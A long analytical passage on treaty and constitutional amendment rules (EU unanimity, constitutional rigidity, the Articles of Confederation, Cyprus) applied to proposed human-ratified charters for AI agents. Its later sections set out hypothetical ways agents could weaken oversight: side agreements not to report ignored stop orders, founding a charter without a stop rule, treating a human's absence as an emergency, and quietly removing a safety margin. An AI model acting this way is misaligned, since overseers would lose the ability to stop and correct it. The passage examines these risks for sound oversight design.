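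In October 2009 he also demanded an exemption from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Lisbon would make legally binding. He said Germans expelled from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War might otherwise use the charter to reclaim property. Most lawyers thought this unlikely, because the charter applies to EU law and does not reopen confiscations from the 1940s.

At the end of October the other leaders promised that when the next country joined the EU, they would extend a British and Polish protocol on the charter to the Czech Republic. The Constitutional Court approved the treaty on 3 November, Klaus signed it that day, and it took effect on 1 December.

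Klaus had unusual power because every other state had already ratified. Any further delay was plainly his doing, but each of them also had two years of work at stake. A promise was easy for them to make and let him sign without appearing to give in. They never carried it out. Croatia joined in 2013 without the protocol, and in 2014 a new Czech government withdrew the request. The concession had depended on later ratification by all the other states and on a Czech government that still wanted it.

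### Britain's refusal and the Fiscal Compact

In December 2011, during the euro crisis, most EU leaders wanted to write stricter limits on government deficits into the treaties. The British prime minister, David Cameron, would agree only in return for safeguards for Britain's financial industry, including unanimity on some financial regulation. The others refused, and Cameron withheld his consent.

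After British Prime Minister David Cameron blocked a treaty amendment in December 2011, 25 of the then 27 member states, all except Britain and the Czech Republic, signed a separate agreement in March 2012, usually called the Fiscal Compact. It obliges euro states to write a balanced-budget rule into national law, with a correction mechanism if they break it. Because it was an ordinary international treaty and not an amendment under Article 48, the signatories could choose their own threshold for entry into force. It took effect on 1 January 2013, after 12 of the 17 euro states had ratified it, and bound only the states that had ratified it.

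Britain's veto left the text of the EU treaties unchanged, but the other states made the change through the Compact, which didn't need Cameron's consent. He therefore obtained none of the safeguards. However, the Compact could not override EU law, and the signatories had to fit the roles they gave the Commission and the Court of Justice within the existing treaties.

Under the lower threshold, Irish voters could still keep their own country out of the Compact, but they could not stop it from taking effect elsewhere. In 2008 their no vote had kept the whole Union under its old rules. In 2012 a no vote would have denied Ireland new loans from the euro states' permanent rescue fund, which were available only to states that had ratified the Compact. Voters approved it that May by 60 per cent to 40.

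AI agents might use the same method. If seven agents want to weaken a stop rule that they can't amend, they could agree not to report ignored stop orders. Their agreement would leave the charter unchanged, so no human would have to ratify it. Human principals would need a rule against such side agreements and a way to detect them.

### For and against unanimity

The main argument for unanimity is that each state remains bound only by what it has accepted. Governments may be more willing to give the Union control over matters such as trade and competition when they know that the other members can't outvote them to take further powers. Ratification also starts a debate at home before a state commits itself. Unanimity may also help with enforcement, because the EU relies on national courts and officials to apply its law, and they might resist a treaty that their own country had rejected.

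Dimitris Triantafyllou, a legal adviser to the Commission, by contrast regards it as undemocratic that one state or its parliament can hold back all the others (*Treaty revision*, 2023). He also argues that fear of a no vote discourages bold proposals long before anyone votes. If so, the record of failed ratifications understates the veto's effect, because it leaves out every reform that governments dropped in advance.

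Enlargement makes unanimous ratification harder. Suppose each state has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying an amendment, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 ratify is 0.98^27, or about 58 per cent. With 35 members it falls to about 49 per cent. If 22 of the 27 were enough, success would be almost certain. The real odds depend on the amendment, since governments negotiate beforehand to remove likely objections and one country's refusal can encourage another's. A new member may add no real obstacle if its preferences fall within the range of the existing members' preferences, but a larger Union is more likely to include a state that blocks an amendment the others would accept.

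The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* calls unanimity "both a shield and a choke point". Unanimity protects states unequally because it favours those that prefer the existing rules. A state that wants less integration can block a transfer of powers to the EU, but it needs every other member's consent to take a power back.

Governments can abandon unanimity only by unanimous consent, because Article 48 also applies to changes to itself. In 2023 the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee proposed that four fifths of the states should be able to revise the treaties. If fewer had ratified after two years, an EU-wide referendum would decide. Triantafyllou observes that this proposal would probably fail unless the states used the four-fifths rule to adopt it before the rule was in force, which would break Article 48. He suggests that a revision ratified by four fifths could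 bind only those states, provided the others kept their existing rights.

SIEPS draws a more cautious conclusion from the same history. Ratification can cause lasting division and require concessions, so governments should change the treaties only when necessary and first look for solutions within the existing text. That advice seems sensible for any single reform, but governments that always follow it will never fix the amendment rule itself, since they can usually manage without doing so.

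### Treaty reform in 2025 and 2026

In June 2022 the Parliament asked for an amendment that would let national leaders use the general passerelle by qualified majority. The Council only had to forward the request to the European Council. In March 2023, Duff complained in *Raising the stakes on constitutional reform* that the Council had still not done so, in breach of its treaty obligations. Article 48 sets no deadline for this step, so ministers could delay a proposal without voting against it.

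On 22 November 2023 the Parliament approved a much larger set of amendments by 291 votes to 274, with 44 abstentions. The amendments would end unanimity in most areas, give the Parliament the right to propose laws, and replace unanimous treaty revision with the four-fifths rule. Fourteen governments would be enough to begin examining them, but the European Council has not called a convention. According to Duff's essay in Verfassungsblog, by September 2026 the European Council had refused even to appoint an outside group of experts to consider options for institutional reform.

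The Parliament returned to the subject in October 2025, calling for use of the passerelles and "targeted amendments" before the EU admits more countries. The Commission had planned to publish its own proposals that November but postponed them. The New Union Post (2025) reported that defence and the EU's long-term budget had taken priority over reform.

Interest grew in 2026, mainly because of vetoes over foreign policy. Eleven states, including France, Germany and Spain, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, asking for more majority voting. They also want states to use "constructive abstention", which lets a government stay out of a decision without blocking it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. The eleven asked for better use of the existing treaties. To revise them, they would need three more states to open the procedure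 and sixteen more to complete it.

The Commission finally published its package on 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports its conclusion that the Union could admit new members under the existing treaties and make any adjustments in the accession treaties. The Commission again recommended passerelles, this time for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy. It also proposed fewer commissioners, but diplomats expected national governments to resist, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026).

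Governments could also change the rules through an accession treaty, which they already have to negotiate and ratify when a country joins. Every existing member would still have to consent, but a government that badly wants Ukraine or Montenegro in the Union might accept a reform as part of the package that it would otherwise refuse. Accession treaties may make only "adjustments" to the EU treaties, however, and SIEPS notes that Court of Justice rulings suggest these must be limited to what accession requires.

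Governments also worry about giving the veto to more states. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) reports that France, Germany and the Netherlands fear that new members could block policies after a change of government, as Hungary did under Viktor Orbán. The Commission's package would allow the EU to suspend a new member's Council vote in the most serious cases of backsliding. As described, the suspension would not affect treaty amendments, because ratification is not a vote in the Council.

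Duff proposes to let four fifths of the leaders, representing two thirds of the population, use the passerelle, and to abolish each national parliament's veto over it. He would have national parliaments ratify the change, avoiding what he calls "feckless plebiscites". His proposal would still need the approval of all 27 states, including those that value the veto most.

The leaders' October conclusions showed no change of approach to internal reform, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026). The European Council (2026) listed the budget for 2028 to 2034, financing for Ukraine and new leaders for the European Central Bank as the main subjects of the leaders' special meeting on 26 and 27 November, but not treaty revision.

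## Rigidity: fewer amendments, or replacement of the whole charter

Nobody has amended the UN Charter since 1973, and EU governments have made no major revision of their treaties since the one that took effect in 2009. Strict amendment rules may explain this, or there may have been few changes that enough governments wanted. Political scientists have tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing large numbers of constitutions. They have also asked whether people who can't amend a constitution eventually replace it. That question matters to a designer who relies on an outside ratifier, because the people who write a replacement may not ask for the ratifier's consent.

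### Why measures of rigidity disagree

Drafters can make a charter rigid, or hard to amend, by requiring a larger majority or by requiring more bodies to agree. Bulgaria requires a three-quarters majority in a single chamber. Ireland requires only simple majorities, but in both chambers of parliament and then in a referendum. Bulgaria therefore ranks as more rigid by the size of the majority, and Ireland by the number of bodies that must agree.

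Such disagreements are common because drafters tend to use supermajorities and additional approving bodies as substitutes for each other. Tsebelis reports that 89 per cent of the countries requiring only one body's approval require at least a two-thirds majority in that body. The figure falls to 63 per cent where two bodies must agree and to 52 per cent where three must.

Earlier indices captured only part of this. Arend Lijphart, for example, sorted countries into four groups by the majority they required to amend. Some indices also include how often a country has amended its constitution. These can't be used to test whether rigidity reduces amendment, because a country that rarely amends would count as rigid for that reason. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton 2015) compared the existing indices and found only three pairs with a correlation above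 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One pair was negatively correlated, so countries that looked rigid on one index tended to look flexible on the other.

### Rules or culture

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton then examined 790 past and present constitutions to see which features of an amendment rule predicted how often a country amended its constitution. They concluded that the features were "never statistically significant" and that the relationship was often the opposite of the expected one. For instance, higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments.

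A better predictor was what Ginsburg and Melton call amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the subject. In Britain, for example, Parliament can change any constitutional rule by an ordinary majority, but politicians usually hold back. Since no survey records such attitudes across countries, Ginsburg and Melton substituted the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. They assigned a zero to countries on their first constitution.

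Tsebelis objects to the substitute because many countries keep the same amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution. If a country amends often under both the old text and the new one, the cause may be a permissive rule that both share. A regression that includes the old rate will then attribute some of the rule's effect to culture. He also objects to including dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the constitution and its amendment rule.

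Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, criticise the same substitute from the opposite position. They believe culture matters a great deal, but that nobody can reduce it to one number. Their example is Greece, where two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between. Ginsburg and Melton had suggested that the delay gives voters time to change their minds. Contiades and Fotiadou reply that amendments hardly feature in Greek elections, and that the main obstacle is the parties' distrust of each other. The drafters meant the election to give the people a larger role, but in practice it mostly makes the process longer.

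Both criticisms seem right, and together they leave Ginsburg and Melton's result in doubt without showing that rules matter. That requires a better test.

### Adding up the thresholds

Tsebelis's test covers the ninety-four countries that counted as democracies in 2013 on Polity, a widely used scale of political regimes. His index adds together the share of votes that an amendment needs in each body that must approve it. In Greece one parliament must approve by three fifths and the next by a simple majority, so the score is

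3/5 + 1/2 = 1.10.

Smaller provisions add or subtract 0.01. Greece gains 0.01 because the first parliament must vote twice and loses 0.01 because the constitution offers an alternative route, so its score stays at 1.10.

When a legislature has two chambers, the second counts only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first's. Tsebelis measures the difference with the ordinary formula for distance, applied to each party's share of the seats. For Germany, where both chambers must approve by two thirds, the distance was 0.281, which gives

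2/3 × (1 + 0.281) ≈ 0.854.

Another 0.01 is added because the two thirds must be of all members, including those who don't attend, which makes the final score 0.864. The average for all ninety-four democracies is 0.88, so Germany's constitution scores as slightly easier to amend than average, despite requiring two supermajorities.

Greece also bars a new revision for five years after the last one, but Tsebelis's calculation leaves this out. Including it would have added only 0.01, because the method gives a procedural delay the same weight as a minor rule about attendance.

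A larger problem for a designer is that the index does not measure what the actors want. In the agents' town, an amendment that needs seven votes out of ten would score 0.7. A required human signature, if it counted like the approval of an elected president, would add about 0.5, for a total of about 1.2, whether the human read every amendment or signed whatever arrived. Tsebelis acknowledges the same weakness in how he scores referendums, which raise a country's score even where voters would never reject what both chambers had passed.

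### Strict rules prevent, loose rules permit

Countries that score as more rigid on this index amend less often. The standardised coefficient is −0.335, so a country one standard deviation more rigid than another has an amendment rate about a third of a standard deviation lower, or roughly one fewer amendment every sixteen years.

Tsebelis estimates that a referendum requirement lowers amendment frequency by half a standard deviation. His coefficient implies slightly more, about 0.6, because a referendum adds 0.5 to a rigidity scale whose standard deviation is 0.27. Either way, the effect is noticeable. The average democracy in his data amends about once every three and a half years, and adding a referendum would reduce that to about once every six years. But the coefficient also implies that rigidity accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment frequency between countries.

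Tsebelis expected much of the remaining variation, because strict rules keep amendments rare whatever people want, while loose rules allow frequent amendment without guaranteeing it. As this predicts, amendment rates vary widely among flexible constitutions and cluster near zero among rigid ones.

Tsebelis also expected the pattern to be clearer for important amendments, because politicians prepare those more carefully and are less likely to start if they expect to fail. To test this, he asked experts on each country to grade its amendments as insignificant, significant or exceptional. The pattern was stronger when he left out the insignificant ones. The grades are somewhat unreliable, since some countries had only one expert and he graded the countries for which nobody replied himself.

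His 2025 book extends the analysis to 103 democracies by using a lower threshold for counting a country as democratic. The results were much the same, and most of the cultural measures proposed by other scholars lost significance when he tested them alongside the index.

Other researchers are divided. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies that found that rigid rules reduced amendment, including one by Tsebelis, and four that found no effect.

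### What the correlations leave open

Politicians who value stability may choose a strict amendment rule and also seldom want to amend. Strict rules and infrequent amendment would then occur together even if the rules had no effect. Tsebelis's comparison can't exclude this possibility.

Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, counted the veto players that a country's party system produces under its amendment rule. Amendments were less likely in countries with more veto players, even among those with similar rules. Among the American states that require support from both parties, amendments were more likely where the largest party held more seats.

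A charter that is rarely amended can still change through judicial reinterpretation. Judges have more freedom to reinterpret the text if they know that politicians will struggle to overrule them by amendment. Tsebelis cites a study by Santoni and Zucchini of Italy between 1956 and 1992, which found that the Constitutional Court challenged laws more often when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart. The choice of who interprets the stop rule therefore matters more if its designer makes it hard to amend.

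Finally, blocking a good amendment lowers the amendment rate as much as blocking a bad one. The designer mainly wants to stop a few harmful amendments, so a low overall rate is weak evidence that a rule does this.

### How long constitutions last

If strict rules block amendments, pressure for change may build until somebody discards the whole text. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tested this on 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. It counted a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement otherwise.

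Constitutions lasted 17 years on average, with averages of 32 years in Western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America. About 7 per cent ended in less than two years, and only 19 per cent are expected to last fifty. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same three scholars, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years.

Flexible constitutions lasted much longer in the 2007 study. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. This is because a president who wants more power than the constitution allows can either amend it or get rid of it, and will more often amend it if amending is easy.

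The gap is striking, but it depends on a doubtful measure of flexibility. Elkins and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an amendment rule affects the chance of an amendment, then used those estimates to score every constitution for flexibility. Eight years later, two of the three researchers found that such features don't reliably predict amendments. If the later finding is right, it is unclear what the flexibility score measures.

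The 2009 book added that extreme flexibility may also shorten a constitution's life. The reasoning, as Friedman (2014) summarises it in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, is that a constitution no longer sets stable limits on politics if anybody can change it at will. Tsebelis doubts the finding, partly because the data again include dictatorships.

In his own rough count of nine democratic constitutions more than a century old, six score below 0.9 on his index, including those of Norway and the Netherlands, and three score above 1.1, including that of the United States. He calls this preliminary evidence for flexibility, but it is weaker than it looks. Scores on the index average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so one would expect about two and a half times as many countries below 0.9 as above 1.1, whatever their age. The ratio in his count is two to one, which is close to that.

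Individual cases don't settle the matter. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton say the Norwegian constitution has lasted two hundred years because it is easy to change. New Hampshire's first constitution, adopted in 1776, had no amendment procedure and lasted eight years, but its drafters had intended it only for the war with Britain. Its 1784 successor is still in force, although for most of that time only a convention could propose amendments, and Friedman notes that voters refused for decades to call one.

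A long-lived constitution can also fail to protect a particular clause. Elkins and colleagues compare cases in which Latin American presidents wanted to stay in office beyond their term limits. In Peru in 1993 and Venezuela in 1999, presidents who couldn't get amendments through the legislature replaced the constitution. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents obtained amendments that let them run again. Those three countries did better by the lifespan measure because their constitutions survived, but all five lost the limit. Mexico kept both its 1917 constitution and its one-term limit, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the document's great legitimacy. An oversight clause resembles a term limit, since its purpose is to restrain the people or agents who would like to amend it. Making a charter easy to amend might help the charter survive but let them remove the clause.

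### The import duty and the thirteen states

The Articles of Confederation took effect in March 1781. They let Congress ask the thirteen states for money but not tax anybody. Any amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature.

A month before the Articles took effect, Congress asked the states for power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay the debts of the war with Britain. Eleven states had agreed by November 1782, when Rhode Island's assembly unanimously refused. Its members objected that the duty would fall hardest on trading states, that collectors who did not answer to Rhode Island would work within its borders, and that Congress would no longer depend on the states for money. Virginia then withdrew its consent.

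In April 1783 Congress tried again, proposing a duty that would last twenty-five years and giving the states a larger role in choosing the collectors. By 1786 every state except New York had accepted it in some form. New York earned a large income from its own duties on goods entering its port, and buyers in Connecticut and New Jersey ultimately paid part of those duties. It agreed to Congress's duty only on terms that Congress would not accept, including state control of the collectors, and in February 1787 its assembly refused to drop them.

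That same month, Congress called a convention in Philadelphia for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. Rhode Island sent nobody. The delegates from the other twelve states wrote a new constitution with a new ratification rule, under which it would take effect once nine states had approved it, and only among the states that did. They also asked for approval from specially elected conventions instead of the state legislatures, which stood to lose power. New Hampshire became the ninth state in June 1788. The new government began work in 1789 without North Carolina and Rhode Island. Rhode Island finally ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

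Elkins and colleagues class this as a replacement, because the founders ignored both their instructions and the amendment procedure. It is the clearest case of people discarding a charter after failing to amend it. If approval by nine states had been enough in 1782, Congress would have had its import duty.

Another explanation for the collapse is that the Articles gave Congress too little power, whatever the amendment rule. Elkins and colleagues mention that it could neither raise taxes nor remove barriers to trade between states. This explanation works together with rigidity, because the failed amendments would have begun to fix those defects.

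The delegates' ambitions are a stronger rival explanation for the replacement of the Articles. James Madison and others wanted a national government that could act directly on citizens, with seats in the legislature distributed by population. An amendment allowing a customs duty would not have satisfied them, and the small states would have fought their plan under any amendment rule. An armed uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in the winter of 1786–87 also persuaded many people that the country needed a stronger government. With an easier amendment rule, the Articles would probably have lasted longer, and the reformers would have lost one of their best arguments. It is much less certain that the Articles would have lasted permanently.

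Rhode Island could veto any amendment to the Articles, but the other states could escape the veto by leaving. They bound only themselves, as the signatories of the EU's Fiscal Compact later did, and there were enough of them to make staying out painful. Nine agents in a town of ten could try the same thing by founding a second town whose charter has no stop article. To prevent this, a human with a veto over the first charter would also need to control something the agents could not take with them, such as the computers they run on.

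### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960 with one of the most rigid constitutions ever written. About 77 per cent of the population were Greek Cypriots and 18 per cent Turkish Cypriots. Greece and Turkey had settled the main terms in Zurich the year before, and the Cypriot leaders accepted them in London under heavy pressure. Voters never got to approve the result.

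The constitution divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign policy, defence and security. The House of Representatives had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax that the other 42 members supported.

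Amendment was even harder. Forty-eight basic articles, which contained most of the power-sharing terms, could not be amended. Amending any other article required the votes of two thirds of each community's members. Britain, Greece and Turkey also guaranteed the basic articles by treaty, and each claimed a right to act if anyone overturned them.

The arrangements soon broke down. In 1961 the vice-president vetoed a plan for an army with mixed units, and Turkish Cypriot members used their separate majority to block tax laws. Greek Cypriot leaders refused to set up the separate municipalities that the constitution required in the five largest towns. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments, which would have abolished the vetoes, the separate majorities and the separate municipalities. Turkey rejected them in mid-December. Fighting between the communities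 began in Nicosia on 21 December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government. The two sides still disagree about whether the Turkish Cypriots walked out or the Greek Cypriots forced them out.

Although nobody could lawfully change the Cypriot charter, the amendment rule seems to have mattered less to its collapse than in America, because no rule could have made the two communities agree. If the drafters had made every article amendable by two thirds of each community's members, Makarios would have needed ten of the fifteen Turkish Cypriot members, who had no reason to vote away their own protections. If two thirds of the whole House had been enough, the 35 Greek Cypriot members could have passed all thirteen amendments alone, but the Turkish Cypriots would probably have resisted just as fiercely.

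The daily deadlock also came mostly from vetoes over ordinary decisions, such as taxes and the army. A constitution with the same amendment rule but fewer of these vetoes might have worked better.

The island's politics offer a better explanation. Many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted partition, and both sides had armed groups left over from the 1950s. It can't have helped that foreign governments had largely settled the constitution, leaving neither community much attached to it. According to Friedman's summary, Elkins and colleagues found in their 2009 book that constitutions last longer when more groups take part in making them and the public ratifies them. Rigidity did block lawful change, and it may have encouraged Makarios to challenge the whole settlement at once, but it was probably not the main cause.

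Nobody has formally replaced the Cypriot constitution. In 1964 the Supreme Court accepted, on grounds of necessity, that the House could legislate without its Turkish Cypriot members, and the House has since amended the constitution without them. Counting only replacements and formal suspensions would therefore make the constitution more than sixty years old. Elkins and colleagues admit that their definition can miss a constitution that has stopped working in practice. A human's veto over agents could disappear in the same way, without any change to the charter's text, if the agents were free to treat the human's absence as an emergency.

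## Human ratification in proposed charters for AI agents

Several researchers proposed charters in 2026 under which agents make many of their own rules but humans must approve changes to the most important ones. The argument for giving humans this power over an oversight clause has five premises:

1. A majority of the agents may vote to weaken the clause.
2. Agents with similar training vote alike, so a higher voting threshold adds little protection.
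3. The human ratifier wants something different from what the agents want.
4. The ratifier can recognise an amendment that weakens oversight.
5. The ratification clause binds in practice.

A designer needs a human ratifier to protect the oversight clause only if the agents might vote to weaken it and a higher voting threshold wouldn't stop them. The ratifier then helps only if they would notice the change and reject it, and the agents would accept that decision. If all five conditions hold, the clause should survive any vote the agents take.

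### Rules that agents write about themselves

Nobody seems to have given agents a stop rule and let them vote on repealing it, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. They ran forty assemblies with six model families. In each, a single model played all the characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated the text and voted on it. Freedom from arbitrary termination was among the most common subjects in the 627 resulting clauses, and every draft prohibited "digital slavery". The models did not spontaneously write provisions about humans.

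A rule that lets one person stop any agent at any time without giving a reason would conflict with freedom from arbitrary termination. But these models invented rights for fictional agents because someone asked them to, and they might not try to change such a rule while working for a company.

Agents also seem reluctant to vote against each other. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents shared a resource and voted on laws that the simulation carried out. A trial run before each vote showed whether a law would remove anyone, and the ballot named the agents affected. In two versions of the game, agents passed 2 of 91 and 2 of 157 laws that would remove an agent, compared with 35 and 38 per cent of laws that only limited how much each agent could take. Some voters may have thought removal was bad policy, so the gap doesn't prove loyalty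 among agents.

Niranjani and colleagues compared rules that agents make for themselves with rules from outside. Six agents played one of three games, while an overseer removed the lowest performer every ten turns. In the public goods game, each player received ten tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so the group did best if everybody contributed, but each player did best by keeping the tokens. Players could also pay to punish one another. The other two games involved gathering resources on a grid and trading in pairs.

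Some groups had no constitution and others wrote their own by majority vote. The rest received a fixed constitution that a search program had developed before play began, by testing and revising candidates over thirty iterations. The researchers scored each run on productivity, survival and lack of harm, with a maximum of about 0.60. In the public goods game, groups with the fixed constitution averaged 0.472, groups that wrote their own rules 0.376, and groups with no constitution 0.336. The fixed constitution also did best on the grid, but neither kind of constitution made a significant difference in trading.

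The fixed constitution for the public goods game told players to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. None of the thirty self-governing groups ever proposed a rule of this kind.

Reluctance to sanction fellow members is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears, because only ten of the thirty groups played the public goods game, where players could pay to punish. Those groups' typical rules included a mild penalty of 5 per cent for contributing too little, though nobody had to pay to impose it. The search program also had thirty iterations to discover punishment, while agents in a forty-turn game had about four rounds of amendments, so the agents may have lacked the time to discover punishment as well as the will to adopt it.

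The main reason to doubt the first premise is that developers train many models to accept human correction, and such agents might vote to keep a stop rule. Researchers could easily test the premise directly by giving agents a charter containing the rule, having a human use it in ways that make the agents lose finished work, and counting the votes for repeal. The premise is only that agents *may* weaken oversight, so even a modest rate of repeal would support it.

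### Similar agents, similar votes

*AgentCity*, the design for an economy of agents, includes a simple model of what shared training does to group decisions. The paper applies it to programs that check one another's work, but it works equally well for votes. With probability ρ all the agents reach the same verdict, and otherwise each decides independently. If each agent has a probability *p* of supporting an amendment that weakens oversight, the chance of at least *k* votes out of ten is

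ρ*p* + (1 − ρ) × (the chance of at least *k* votes from ten independent agents).

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent.

| Correlation between agents (ρ) | Chance of at least seven votes | Chance of all ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 27.0% |

Requiring unanimity instead of seven votes makes the amendment almost impossible to pass if the agents vote independently, but lowers its chance of passing by half a percentage point if the correlation between them is 0.5.

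A designer could try to reduce the correlation by mixing models from different companies, which lowered approval rates in the simulated towns. Ricaud and Galushko also found that model families have different priorities. Half of the Z-AI model's clauses concerned cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12 per cent of GPT-OSS's. But assemblies from all the families tended to agree on core provisions, including freedom from arbitrary termination, so a mixed town may disagree about taxes and still agree about the stop rule.

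Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on the same model behaved differently among agents running on other models than among copies of themselves, so a designer can't predict how a mixed town will vote by testing each model separately. The most useful evidence would be votes by mixed groups on amendments about oversight, which researchers could use to estimate ρ for those amendments.

### Three designs that require human consent

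*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a charter for agents that run buildings. Separate agents act for the building's operator, the tenants and the electricity grid, and another tracks carbon emissions. One ordinary rule sets a summer temperature band of 21 to 26 degrees Celsius, but the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by up to one degree in return for payment. One entrenched rule caps the temperature in occupied rooms at 28 degrees. Amending an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human's sign-off.

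A program called the verifier checks each command against a thermal model of the building before it reaches any equipment. In Ghoroghi's worked example, an office receives a request from the grid to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The operator's agent proposes letting the building warm up. The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, adds a margin of 1.2 degrees for error, and rejects the plan because the result exceeds the limit of 28. The agent submits a milder plan, which the verifier accepts 47 seconds after the request.

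The example shows how the charter would control a command, but not how anyone would amend an entrenched rule. The amendment procedure takes up one line of the machine-readable charter, which doesn't identify the human who signs. This omission matters because the parties act through agents, and if those agents can also consent to amendments, the sign-off may be the only step that involves a person.

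*AgentCity* gives agents no vote on its "foundational contracts", which define the economy's purpose and limits. An Override Panel of at least five people holds the power to amend them. The contracts run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and reject unauthorized changes.

This is closer to a human monopoly on amendment than to ratification. It avoids the deadlock in the earlier example, where agents could block a human who wanted to tighten the rules. But agents also can't stop a panel from weakening oversight by mistake.

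The NetX framework is closer to ordinary outside ratification. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes an organisation whose members gain votes by depositing tokens. Software rejects any proposal that violates core safety or ethical rules. A reviewing agent then assesses the remaining constitutional amendments and reports to a human board, which ratifies them. The board consists of directors, scientists and core staff of the NetX Foundation, the organisation behind the framework. Another planned agent would vote on behalf of passive members, so agents could cast many of the votes even if most members were people.

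| Design | Who proposes an amendment | Who must consent | How the design enforces its rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoroghi | Not specified | Every class of party, and a human | A verifier between the agents and the equipment | Described, with a worked example |
| *AgentCity* | The human panel | The human panel | Access controls in blockchain contracts | Small pilots; main experiments in progress |
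| NetX, by Ruan | Members with voting tokens | The members' vote, then a human board | Automatic screening, with the board as final authority | Described, with an invented case study |

None of these designs has yet produced evidence about human ratification. *AgentCity* reports only small pilots with mock contracts, and in its main experiments a program following fixed rules will stand in for the human panel, so even good results would not show how people decide. The NetX paper's worked example of a constitutional change adds a restriction after an agent starts to produce suspiciously smooth exchange rates, and doesn't show the board refusing to relax one. The designs are also not fully independent, since Anbang Ruan wrote the NetX paper and co-wrote *AgentCity*.

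As of December 2026, nobody appears to have deployed a charter for AI agents with a human ratification clause. Most agents that meet on the open internet have no charter to amend. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the network around OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. More than 770,000 agents had registered on its social network, and about 12 per cent were active during the study period. Ruan looked for 64 functions that a governed society would need, such as ways to make rules and settle disputes, and found public evidence of at most 19 per cent of them. The checklist comes from a sociological theory that not everyone accepts, but the study is unlikely to have overlooked a shared constitution.

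### Whose interests the ratifier has

A ratifier may want something different from the agents and still approve their amendment. In the earlier example, a ratifier whose ideal was 5 approved a cut from 8 to the agents' ideal of 3. The third premise therefore needs the stronger condition that the ratifier prefers the present clause to any amendment the agents would offer.

Human principals may not meet that condition. If lighter oversight lets an agent finish more work, the person it works for gets much of the benefit, while the risk may fall on somebody else. *AgentCity* deals with part of this problem by excluding from its panel anyone whose account has ties to a participating agent. A designer who follows that rule can't use the arrangement assumed in the examples so far, in which each agent's principal ratifies.

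Ghoroghi instead requires consent from every group that the rules bind. An operator might accept a hotter building in return for a payment from the grid, but the tenants would have to sit in the heat, so the change needs their consent too. This makes it more likely that at least one ratifier wants to keep the temperature ceiling. Ghoroghi acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that an agent the tenants didn't choose may represent them.

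To test whether ratifiers have different aims, researchers could ask them privately which level of oversight they want before they see any proposal. Researchers could also run identical groups of agents with and without a ratifier and compare what they propose. Counting refusals would be a poor test, because agents, like EU governments, may drop proposals they expect to fail. A strong ratifier and a careless one could then both approve every proposal they receive.

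### A weakening that leaves the number alone

Ghoroghi's temperature ceiling shows how hard it can be to recognise an amendment that weakens a rule. The verifier tests ordinary rules against the model's central prediction, but entrenched rules against the worst case within the model's margin of error. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the ceiling of 28 therefore rules out any plan with a predicted temperature above 26.8.

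Suppose the agents propose to simplify the charter by testing all rules against the central prediction, without the margin that covers 95 per cent of cases. The ceiling would still be 28 degrees, but the verifier would accept a plan with a predicted temperature of exactly 28. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the chance that a plan at the limit overheats the room would rise from about one in forty to one in two. A ratifier who checked only that the ceiling was still 28 would approve the change.

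A busy ratifier might ask other agents to look for such problems. *AgentCity* calculates that three independent reviewers that each detect half of all subtle faults would together detect 87.5 per cent. If all three always reach the same verdict because they run on the same model, they would detect only 50 per cent. The reviewers may also share the voting agents' view of what counts as a fault.

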